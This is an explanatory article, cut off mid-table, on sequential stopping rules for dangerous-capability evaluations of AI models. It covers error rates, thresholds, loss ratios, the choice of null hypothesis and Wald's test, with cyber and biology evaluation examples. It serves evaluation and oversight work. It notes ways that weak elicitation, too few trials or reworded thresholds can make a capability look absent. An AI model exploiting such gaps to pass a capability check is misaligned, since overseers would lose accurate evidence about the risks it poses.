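# Sequential stopping rules for dangerous capability evaluations

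## What the evaluator decides, and why checking early changes the error rates

Under a sequential stopping rule, an investigator checks results as they arrive and stops collecting data once the results meet conditions set in advance. Statisticians developed such rules for factory inspection and clinical trials. Evaluators of AI models have begun to use them because a single run on a hard task can cost hundreds of dollars and take more than a day.

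A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help bring about serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network or designing a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes this from testing for misalignment, which is about whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they give the model stand-in tasks and count how often it succeeds. A stopping rule can settle the count, but evaluators must judge separately how much it reveals about real harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models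 from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage practical work.

An evaluator's verdict can affect when and how a developer releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating. By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provided outside evidence in December. It had built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports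 that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If OpenAI had wrongly judged the capability absent, it might have released the model without the extra protections, and if it had wrongly judged the capability present, it would have delayed and restricted the model for little benefit.

### Trials, errors and verdicts

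A trial is one independent run of the model on a task. The evaluator scores the trial as a success if the model shows the dangerous capability or behaviour being tested, and as a failure otherwise. If the evaluator runs every task the same number of times, the number of trials is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of runs per task, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains.

The success rate, p, is the probability that one trial succeeds, for a given model, task set and method of elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and compute that the evaluator uses to draw out what the model can do. Evaluators can only estimate p from the results of trials. For example, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", an earlier simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The observed proportion is 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7%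 to 65%.

To turn a count into a verdict the evaluator needs two reference points. The danger threshold is the success rate at or above which the capability counts as present. The acceptable rate is a lower success rate, at which the evaluator wants to be able to declare the capability absent. These give two possible errors:

- A miss is declaring the capability absent when its success rate is at or above the danger threshold.
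- A false alarm is declaring it present when its success rate is at or below the acceptable rate.

The evaluation can end with a verdict of "present", "absent" or "inconclusive". It is inconclusive when the budget runs out before the evidence supports either of the other two verdicts. An inconclusive verdict is neither a miss nor a false alarm, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the model. A developer who releases it has in practice treated "inconclusive" as "absent", and the stated miss probability does not cover that decision.

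In the example used throughout, an evaluator sets the acceptable rate at 1% and the danger threshold at 5%, and tolerates a miss probability of at most 1% and a false-alarm probability of at most 10%. The limit on misses is lower because the evaluator assigns a greater loss to a miss than to a false alarm. The ratio of these two losses is called the loss ratio.

### What a fixed number of trials can establish

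The usual starting point is the binomial model. It treats the trials as flips of a biased coin: each one succeeds with the same probability p, and the result of one has no influence on the next. The probability of exactly x successes in n trials is then

C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n trials succeed. The rest of the expression is the probability of any one such arrangement. If the evaluator draws a task at random for every trial, p is the average success rate over the whole task set. If every trial uses the same task, p describes that task alone. Trials that share a fault, such as a broken tool, are not independent, and the formula then overstates how much they reveal.

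Small samples often miss rare successes. A model with a 5% success rate will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so ten straight failures are poor grounds for declaring the capability absent. The probability of an unbroken run of failures falls below 1% only at 90 attempts. Any stopping rule that declares absence after fewer than 90 straight failures will therefore miss a 5% capability more than 1% of the time.

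Ninety trials are still not enough for the running example. If a single success in 90 trials counted as "present", a harmless model with a 1% success rate would trigger a false alarm about 60% of the time. The smallest fixed plan that meets both limits has 229 trials and gives a verdict of "absent" for four or fewer successes and "present" for five or more. Its miss probability is 0.97% at a success rate of 5%, and its false-alarm probability is 8.2% at a success rate of 1%. The plan guarantees nothing for success rates between 1% and 5%. At a success rate of 2.5%, the verdict would be "present" about 68% of the time, and neither verdict would count as an error under the definitions above.

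### Why evaluators want to look early

Running 229 trials costs almost nothing for a multiple-choice question but can be impractical for an agent (a model that works through a long task with tools). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on AISI's hardened network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and lasted 42.6 hours, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours. The table multiplies these figures by 229, along with those for the easier "Last Ones" network in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

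| Model and test | Cost of one trial | Cost of 229 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hardened network | $429 | about $98,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, hardened network | $168 | about $38,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, "The Last Ones" | about $85 | about $19,500 |
| GLM-5.2, "The Last Ones" | about $46 | about $10,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, "The Last Ones" | about $1.19 | about $270 |

The figures in the first two rows are probably too low for a model that rarely succeeds. They come from successful runs, whereas a failing run may continue until it exhausts its token budget (the maximum number of tokens, or units of text, that a model may read and write in one trial). AISI suggests that difficult tasks may need tens of millions of tokens per attempt, because a model sometimes finds the solution only late in a run. Tasks other than network attacks can also be expensive. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing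 When to Stop* that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

In practice evaluators run far fewer trials. AISI ran ten per model for its averages on "The Last Ones", and GPT-6.2 Astra attempted the hardened network twelve times. Twelve were plenty in that case, since the model succeeded every time. Against the running example's thresholds even two would have done: a model with a 1% success rate succeeds in both of its first two trials only once in 10,000 evaluations. An evaluator bound to the fixed plan would still have had 227 trials to pay for. (The extra runs do have other uses, such as measuring how long a break-in takes.)

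Stopping early saves time as well as money. AISI points out in *Optimal stopping* that evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. An early finding of "present" also lets the developer start on safeguards sooner. Researchers stop some clinical trials early for a similar reason. Once it is clear that one treatment is better, it is hard to justify giving patients the other.

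### What repeated checking does to the error rates

A look is a point during sampling when the evaluator checks the results and may stop. An evaluator can save trials by applying an ordinary fixed-sample test at several looks and stopping as soon as it gives a clear answer, but the test's guaranteed error rates then no longer hold.

In the running example, the evaluator checks the results after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 229 trials. At each check, the evaluator calculates the probability of getting at least as many successes as observed if the true success rate were only 1%, and declares the capability present if that probability is 10% or less. If the evaluator made only one of these checks, the probability of a false alarm would be at most 10%. The last column gives the probability that the evaluator has raised a false alarm by that point when the model's true success rate is 1%.

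| Trials so far | Successes needed for "present" | False alarms if this were the only look | False alarms so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| 150 | 4 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| 229 | 5 | 8.2% | 17.0% |

Checking early raises the false-alarm probability from 8.2% to 17%, because an early run of luck can now end the evaluation. Under the fixed plan, a harmless model that succeeded twice in its first 50 trials would usually finish with fewer than five successes and receive the correct verdict. With the early checks, the evaluation stops and wrongly flags the model as dangerous.

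Checking early also raises the chance of missing a capability. Suppose the evaluator uses the same five looks but stops early only to declare the capability absent, and does so whenever the fixed-sample calculation gives a model with a 5% success rate a 1% or smaller chance of so few successes. The evaluator would then stop after 100 trials with no successes, after 150 with at most one, or after 200 with at most three. The chance of missing a 5% capability rises from just under 1% to about 1.8%.

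The textbook case is a test at the 5% level on roughly normal data, with equally spaced looks. Two looks raise the error rate to about 8%, five to about 14%, and ten to nearly 20%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that McPherson, a British statistician, presented the ten-look figure to medical readers in 1974. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a rate of 26.1% for a website experiment with a test after every observation.

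The increase slows because successive looks share most of their data, but it never stops. According to the course chapter *Early Stopping*, when batches are equally sized, the correlation between the test statistics at an earlier look j and a later look k is the square root of j/k. The statistic after 10,000 observations therefore has a correlation of only 0.1 with the statistic after 100, so the later look adds an almost independent 5% chance of error. An investigator who can always collect more data and test again will eventually reject a true hypothesis. The chapter includes a simulation of 1,000 observations with no real effect, tested after each new observation from the twentieth onwards. The p-value fell below 0.05 several times, and an investigator waiting for a significant result could have stopped at any of them.

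An evaluator can still look at the results early if the stopping rule accounts for the number of looks. McPherson calculated that an investigator who plans ten looks, and requires a significance level of 1.07% at each instead of 5%, keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Each look then requires stronger evidence than a single fixed-sample test would. McPherson also insisted that the protocol state the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

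### From wartime factories to AI evaluation

Abraham Wald developed the first general theory of sequential testing during the Second World War, in a research group at Columbia University, to control the quality of industrial production with less inspection. His sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester decide after every observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or continue. It never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test might go on forever if the truth lay between the two hypotheses. For independent trials like those above, it does end eventually, but it can take a very long time. Medical statisticians preferred a small number of planned looks. Peter Armitage, who trained McPherson, developed sequential methods for medicine in the 1950s,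 and Stuart Pocock in 1977 and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979 published the stopping conditions that trials still use. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need to fix the exact timing of the looks in advance, and by 1998 American and European drug regulators had endorsed the approach. Sequential methods reached AI evaluation much later. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, urged the field to give up fixed-size benchmarks and applied Pocock's method to a public leaderboard of vision-language models. In August 2026 Pilditch, at AISI, introduced optstop, an open-source tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough.

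## Stating the claim, the thresholds and the cost of each error

All of these methods take two success rates and two error limits as inputs. The evaluator has to choose these values and state the claim being tested before the first trial. An evaluator who chooses after seeing some results can usually find a combination that supports the more convenient verdict, and the stated error probabilities then no longer hold.

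### What to write down before the first trial

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, suggest working backwards from the decision. The designer identifies who will use the result and for what, describes the threat, picks a capability that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and sets the threshold last. Their example concerns software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites and might use a model to attack their employer. The capability worth testing is spreading from one machine to others inside the network, not general programming skill, which these developers already have. The example threshold is code that spreads this way and causes damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute does much more harm once the results are in.

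If the task in the running example were a simulated network attack, the written plan might look like this:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model takes over the simulated network in a single run |
| Trial | One run on a fresh copy of the network, with no memory of earlier runs |
| Elicitation method | Named prompts and tools, cyber safeguards off, 50 million tokens per run |
| Danger threshold (p_D) | 5% |
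| Acceptable rate (p_S) | 1% |
| Error limits | 1% for misses, 10% for false alarms |
| Largest budget | 300 trials |

The wording of the claim can change the verdict. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic, its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same test results could therefore support a verdict of "present" under the old wording and "absent" under the new one.

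The definition of a trial matters just as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The published figures therefore give a rate per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers cannot work out the rate for the individual responses that users receive. Kaur also warns that a hundred probes count as only one trial if an expert chooses each in light of the last reply.

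A verdict of "absent" covers only the elicitation method in the plan. In September 2026 an outside *Review of the CB risk determination* (chemical and biological) examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The reviewers thought the finding was probably right, but noted that on one biological design task the model could use only a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. By their estimate the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, and the model might have scored higher with more. To check for this kind of problem, Kaur recommends trying the same method on a reference model known to have the capability and reporting how often the method succeeds.

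The danger threshold should depend on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may do harm with a model that succeeds once in a hundred runs, but an attacker with a single chance needs a much higher rate. The acceptable rate should be no lower than the rate that harmless models reach through luck or scoring mistakes, or the evaluator will keep flagging them.

### Why one threshold is not enough

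The acceptable rate is set below the danger threshold, and the evaluator will tolerate either verdict for a model whose rate falls between them. With a single threshold of 5%, the capability would have to be declared "absent" in a model at 4.9% and "present" in a model at 5%, and no practical number of trials can tell the two apart. The table gives the approximate size of the smallest fixed plan that keeps misses to 1% and false alarms to 10% when the danger threshold is 5%.

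| Acceptable rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 229 |
| 2% | about 500 |
| 3% | about 1,300 |
| 4% | about 5,600 |

Halving the gap at least quadruples the number of trials needed. An evaluator who can run only 300 trials can therefore set the acceptable rate at 1% but not at 2%.

In the gap between the thresholds, the verdict depends largely on luck. The 229-trial plan declares the capability absent about 52% of the time if the true success rate is 2%, 18% of the time at 3%, and 5% of the time at 4%. None of these verdicts counts as an error, but an evaluator who finds an 18% chance of declaring the capability absent at a 3% success rate unacceptable has set the danger threshold too high, and should lower it and run the extra trials. Results close to the threshold also call for more caution about problems the count doesn't capture, such as weak elicitation. AISI similarly says that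 confidence in arguments that a model is too incapable to be dangerous should fall as the results approach the threshold.

### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the investigator rejects only if the results would be improbable were it true. An evaluator can start from the null that the capability is absent and require evidence of danger, or from the null that it is present at or above the danger threshold and require evidence of safety. Under the first null, a false alarm is a type I error and a missed danger is a type II error; under the second, these are swapped. The significance level directly limits the type I error rate, while the type II error rate depends on the number of trials.

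| | Null: absent (p at most 1%) | Null: present (p at least 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict if the evaluator rejects the null | Present | Absent |
| Type I error | False alarm | Miss |
| Type II error | Miss | False alarm |
| Default verdict when trials are too few | Absent | Present |

Suppose the evaluator can run only 50 trials. With "absent" as the null hypothesis and a 10% limit on false alarms, two successes are enough to declare the capability present. An evaluator who treats every failure to reject as "absent" will then miss about 28% of models with a 5% success rate, because they will produce fewer than two successes. With "present" as the null hypothesis and a 1% limit on misses, every model would fail, including one that could never do the task. Even zero successes would not be enough to declare the capability absent, because a model with a 5% success rate has a 7.7% chance of that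 result.

With 229 trials, the choice of null makes no difference, since every possible count rejects one null or the other. The choice matters when the evaluation is too small, which is common when evaluators run ten or twelve trials per model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test against a safety threshold. They applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

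The laboratory trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier had a similar weakness. The researchers expected 18.8% of participants with only the internet, and 40.4% of those with a model, to complete the core sequence of tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) estimates that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so its lack of a significant result is weak evidence against a doubling. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based work, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. Both findings may be accurate because the tasks were different, but the laboratory trial offers little reassurance.

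### How pesticide regulators reversed the null

European regulators had the same difficulty with pesticides and honeybees. Field studies used to start from "no effect", and regulators often took a non-significant result as evidence of safety. Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*, cite an analysis of 63 studies of neonicotinoid insecticides. None had enough power to detect a 7% fall in colony size, and fewer than 27% could detect even a fall of more than 35%. (Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.)

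In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reversed the null hypothesis in its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*. A field study now starts from the assumption that the pesticide shrinks colonies by more than 10%, and the applicant has to show otherwise. If the evidence is too weak, the conclusion is "high risk". EFSA no longer needs to demand a minimum sample size, because a small study only makes approval less likely. But the test still allows a 20% chance of passing a pesticide that shrinks colonies by exactly 10%, compared with the 1% chance of a miss in the running example.

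In *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024), Hotopp and colleagues accepted that the reversal was reasonable when earlier tests had already found harm. But in their simulations, harmless pesticides usually failed the test. To allow for natural variation, they proposed measuring the loss of bees from the lower end of the control group's 90% confidence interval instead of its average.

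Wintermantel and colleagues simulated both tests 5,000 times per scenario and found that they had the same trade-off between wrongly passing and wrongly failing a pesticide, but the altered test was more lenient. With ten sites per group, it passed 48% of pesticides that reduced colony size by 12%. It also made imprecise studies more likely to pass a pesticide, since a noisier control group has a lower starting point. The harmless pesticides had failed because the simulated studies were about half the usual size. With nine sites per group, a harmless pesticide would pass EFSA's test 80% of the time, while one that reduced colony size by 5% would need about 34 sites for the same chance. An AI evaluator who finds that harmless models keep failing should run more trials or openly raise the permitted miss probability, rather than change the definition of "absent".

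There is still a case for starting from "absent". A few successes can demonstrate a capability, whereas demonstrating absence always takes many trials. If older models have shown no sign of the capability and a verdict of "present" would cause long delays, it is reasonable to ask for positive evidence first. For very rare behaviours, starting from "present" may mean that no model can pass within any realistic budget. Kaur calculates this limit, which a later section covers.

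The argument for starting from "present" is mainly about incentives. The developer usually wants the verdict "absent" and often controls how much testing takes place, so it gains from testing less if "absent" is the default. *The use of statistical tools in field testing* makes the equivalent argument about genetically modified crops, that starting from harm makes whoever wants to demonstrate safety responsible for running large, careful experiments. Starting from "present" seems the better choice when a miss could contribute to mass casualties, provided the evaluator checks beforehand that the budget is large enough for a harmless model to pass.

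### How unequal costs set the evidence required

The evaluator's initial beliefs and the loss ratio L (the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm) determine how strong the evidence that a capability is absent must be.

Suppose for simplicity that the true success rate is either p_D or p_S. The prior odds, O_0, are the probability of p_D divided by the probability of p_S before testing, so "even odds" means O_0 = 1. The results enter through the likelihood ratio, Λ, which is the probability of the results at the danger threshold divided by their probability at the acceptable rate. After x successes in n trials,

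Λ = (p_D / p_S)^x × ((1 − p_D) / (1 − p_S))^(n − x)

Bayes' theorem gives the odds after testing as O_0 × Λ. Declaring absence has an expected cost equal to the probability of danger multiplied by the cost of a miss. Declaring presence has an expected cost equal to the probability that the model is acceptable multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Absence is the cheaper verdict, or at least no more expensive, when L × O_0 × Λ is at most 1. The evaluator should therefore declare the capability absent only if

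Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O_0)

In the running example, each success multiplies Λ by 5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so one success cancels about 39 failures. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the prior odds are even, Λ has to fall to 1/100. That takes 112 trials with no successes, 152 with one, or 192 with two.

Kaur applies the same loss ratio and prior odds to rates that are lower and closer together. Separating a 1% success rate from 0.5% takes 915 trials without a success, separating 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204, and separating 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097. The numbers are large because failures are common under both hypotheses. At 1% against 0.5%, each failure lowers Λ by only about half a percent. When both rates fall tenfold, each failure provides about a tenth as much information.

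These are best cases because they assume that the model never succeeds. A model with an acceptable success rate of 0.5% would get through 915 trials without a success only about 1% of the time, so an evaluator who required zero successes would reject about 99% of such models, which the test is supposed to clear. Under the general formula, each success raises Λ, and at these rates it takes about 138 further failures to offset the increase. When successes are allowed, a 0.5% model needs about 3,000 trials on average to bring Λ down to 1/100.

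The rule picks the verdict with the lower expected cost, given the results so far. It leaves out the cost of further trials, so deciding whether to run another one takes a separate calculation. It also does not guarantee a particular miss probability. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% belief that the capability is present and keeps L at 100. Then 59 clean trials are enough, although about 5% of models at the danger threshold would pass. An evaluator who has promised a 1% limit on misses also has to meet that limit, which takes at least 90 clean trials.

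### The recommendation for human-uplift studies

Human-uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who have only ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement in performance, with at least 95% power at a 5% significance level. Researchers would register their plans in advance, ideally through a secure system run by the national AI safety institutes. If they found no significant effect, they would still have to test whether the effect lies within preset limits before claiming that the model is safe.

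In a standard two-group comparison, raising power from the customary 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more participants and cuts the probability of missing the chosen effect from 20% to 5%. This only makes misses as rare as false alarms, which is a modest change if misses are far more harmful. The running example goes further by allowing a false-alarm rate ten times the miss rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with the full effect sizes.

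This advice suits a study that starts from "absent". If the evaluator starts from "present", the correction limits misses, and relaxing it makes them more likely. For example, if a model has ten dangerous capabilities and each test has a 1% chance of missing its capability, the chance of missing at least one is nearly 10%. An evaluator who wants to clear a model on all ten should therefore keep the correction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive versions of it for testing several capabilities at once.

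### Disputed costs and the price of caution

Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that a model might help cause, and the prior odds are also a matter of judgement. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while most of the harm from a miss may fall on other people, so a developer will tend to prefer a lower loss ratio than the public would.

A stopping rule without explicit costs and priors still depends on judgements. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, points out that conventional trial designs also depend on uncertain assumptions, such as the expected size of an effect, and that critics can challenge a prior more easily when it is written down. The error limits in the running example involve a similar judgement. Wald's test (next section) converts them into a cut-off of about 1/90 for declaring absence, the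 same cut-off that L × O_0 = 90 would give.

Drug regulators have begun to accept the explicit approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers sceptical priors and sensitivity analyses in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and expects sponsors to specify success criteria in advance. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three ways to set these criteria. A sponsor can match a conventional false-positive rate, require a stated probability that the benefit is large enough, or weigh benefits against risks. The loss-ratio rule is an example of the last.

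Choosing an enormous loss ratio to settle the dispute would be a mistake. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations lead to unnecessary restrictions and may also erode trust, so that people take less notice when a real danger appears. The restrictions can affect ordinary users. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, and said that users would see far fewer of them on questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Those safeguards screen individual questions rather than test a model's capabilities, but a verdict of "present" can lead to similar restrictions.

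An evaluator can publish a sensitivity table to show how much the disagreement matters. This one gives the number of clean trials needed to declare the capability absent in the running example.

| Loss ratio (L) | 1% prior probability of danger | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| 100 | 1 | 59 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 115 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 112 | 171 | 224 |

A separate limit on misses is useful because, as the top left corner of the table shows, someone confident enough that the capability is absent could otherwise skip the evaluation. With the 1% limit, every cell requires at least 90 clean trials. Above that minimum, a tenfold disagreement about L or the prior odds changes the number of clean trials required by only about 56. After 115 clean trials, only people whose views match one of the three most demanding cells would still object to a verdict of "absent", and another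 109 clean trials would satisfy them too. With thresholds of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same tenfold disagreement would take about 4,600 clean trials to resolve.

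## Testing after every trial: the sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), turns the likelihood ratio Λ from the last section into a stopping rule. The evaluator fixes a lower and an upper threshold for Λ in advance, then runs trials until Λ reaches one of them. The evaluator declares the capability absent at the lower threshold and present at the upper one.

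### Keeping score

The natural logarithm of Λ is easier to work with, because each trial adds or subtracts a fixed amount. This score starts at zero. A success adds ln(p_D / p_S) and a failure subtracts ln((1 − p_S) / (1 − p_D)). In the running example, a success adds ln 5, or 1.609, and a failure subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041.

Wald's formulas for the two boundaries use only the error probabilities that the evaluator is willing to accept:

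upper boundary = ln((1 − miss probability) / false-alarm probability)

lower boundary = ln(miss probability / (1 − false-alarm probability))

With a 1% miss probability and a 10% false-alarm probability, the upper boundary is ln(0.99/0.10) = +2.29 and the lower boundary is ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.50. The lower boundary is further from zero because the evaluator has set a stricter limit on misses than on false alarms.

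With no successes, the score first reaches the lower boundary at trial 110, when it is −4.54. One success can't bring the score to the upper boundary, but two can if both come within the first 24 trials. If the second success comes at trial 24, the score is 2 × 1.609 − 22 × 0.041, or about 2.31, which is enough to stop the test. One more failure before the second success would leave the score at 2.27, and the test would continue.

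Only the number of successes and the number of trials affect the score, so the evaluator can work out the whole rule beforehand:

| Successes | "Present" if the last of them comes by trial | "Absent" if there are no more by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 110 |
| 1 | – | 150 |
| 2 | 24 | 190 |
| 3 | 64 | 230 |
| 4 | 104 | 270 |
| 5 | 144 | 310 |

If the model succeeds on trials 10 and 30, the second success comes too late for a verdict of "present". A third success by trial 64 would end the test with that verdict. If there is no third success by trial 190, the test ends there with a verdict of "absent". A model that succeeds on every trial gets a verdict of "present" after two trials.

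### Why the boundaries are approximate

The formulas come from comparing how likely the same results are at the two success rates. Any sequence of results that ends in "absent" has a score at or below −4.50, so it is at most 1/90 as likely at a 5% success rate as at 1%. The probability of a miss is the sum over all such sequences at the 5% rate, so it is at most 1/90 of the probability of correctly declaring absence at the 1% rate. If the test clears 90% of models at the acceptable rate, it misses at most 1% of those at the danger threshold. The same reasoning applies to the upper boundary, since every sequence that ends in "present" is at least 9.9 times as likely at 5% as at 1%.

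Wald set his boundaries by treating an inequality as an equality, which is correct only if the score lands exactly on a boundary. The score usually jumps past the boundary, by an amount called the overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that the test with these boundaries guarantees neither the stated error probabilities nor the smallest expected number of trials. This is easy to overlook in software for AI evaluation. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse, uses Wald's boundaries but presents both error limits as guaranteed.

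In the running example, overshoot affects the two errors differently. A failure moves the score by only 0.041, so the score can't fall far past the lower boundary. A success moves it by 1.609, and two successes in the first two trials take it to 3.22, well above the upper boundary of 2.29. The evaluator can calculate the real error probabilities by tracking the probability of each success count from trial to trial and removing the cases that have already stopped. The false-alarm probability is 6.0%, well below the 10% limit, and the miss probability is 1.01%, slightly above its limit.

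An evaluator who has promised a 1% limit can fix this by using simpler boundaries, ln(miss probability) = −4.61 and ln(1 / false-alarm probability) = +2.30, which keep both errors within their limits however far the score overshoots. A run with no successes then takes 112 trials instead of 110, the same number that a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds gave earlier. The deadlines for "present" in the table stay the same. Fischer and Ramdas instead adjust the score so that it doesn't overshoot. Their test also guarantees both error limits, and in their simulations it needed fewer trials than the test with Wald's boundaries.

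The likelihood ratio is also the simplest example of an e-process, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. A later section uses more general e-processes for evaluations that change while they are running.

### How many trials the test saves

Wald also approximated the average length of the test by dividing the average final score by the average change in score per trial. At a 1% success rate, the score falls by about 0.0247 per trial. It finishes at −4.50 about 90% of the time and at +2.29 about 10% of the time, for an average of −3.82, so the test takes about 154 trials. At a 5% success rate, the same calculation gives 54 trials.

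These figures are too low because they also ignore overshoot. The exact averages are 166 trials at 1% and 68 at 5%, compared with 229 for the fixed plan. On average, the test saves 28% of the trials when the model is at the acceptable rate and 70% when it is at the danger threshold. The comparison slightly understates the benefit because the sequential test raises fewer false alarms than the evaluator asked for. A fixed plan that kept false alarms to 6% would need 259 trials.

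The saving is smaller for "absent" because failures are weak evidence. Even a model that never succeeds needs 110 trials, a little under half of the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings in a similar range. When the capability is absent, their sequential test for absence gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average. The saving depends on the thresholds, the error limits and the model's true success rate.

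Bhardwaj applies the test to success rates that are much easier to tell apart. In the worked example, an agent should pass 90% of its runs, and the tester wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%, with error limits of 5% and 10%. Bhardwaj gives an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, against 109 for a fixed test. The figure of 34 is wrong, because the formulas in the paper give about 54 trials in both cases, which is still about half as many as the fixed test needs. In experiments with five models, Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78%, but a tester shouldn't plan a budget around it, because tests end early for agents that are far from the decision boundary.

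### Optimal at two success rates, but not between them

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests whose error probabilities are no higher, this test minimises the expected number of trials under both hypotheses at once (*Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules*, 2008). In the running example, no other rule with a 1.01% miss probability and a 6.0% false-alarm probability needs fewer trials on average at either 1% or 5%. A rule that used the full 10% allowance for false alarms could need fewer.

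The theorem doesn't cover success rates between the two thresholds, where the test can be slow. At a success rate of about 2.5%, the gains from successes and the losses from failures cancel out on average, so the score doesn't tend toward either boundary. The average length of the test rises to about 208 trials at a 2% success rate, close to its peak. That is still below 229, but some evaluations run much longer than the average. At 2%, about 31% of evaluations are still undecided after 230 trials. At 2.5%, one evaluation in a hundred lasts 790 trials or more.

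With stricter error limits, even the average number of trials can exceed the size of a fixed plan. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) gives exact results for success-or-failure trials. It compares Wald's test with one designed to keep the highest average across all possible success rates as low as possible, and finding such a test is known as the Kiefer–Weiss problem. The table gives the results for distinguishing a 5% success rate from 15% when the true rate is about 9%.

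| | Both errors 1% | Both errors 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
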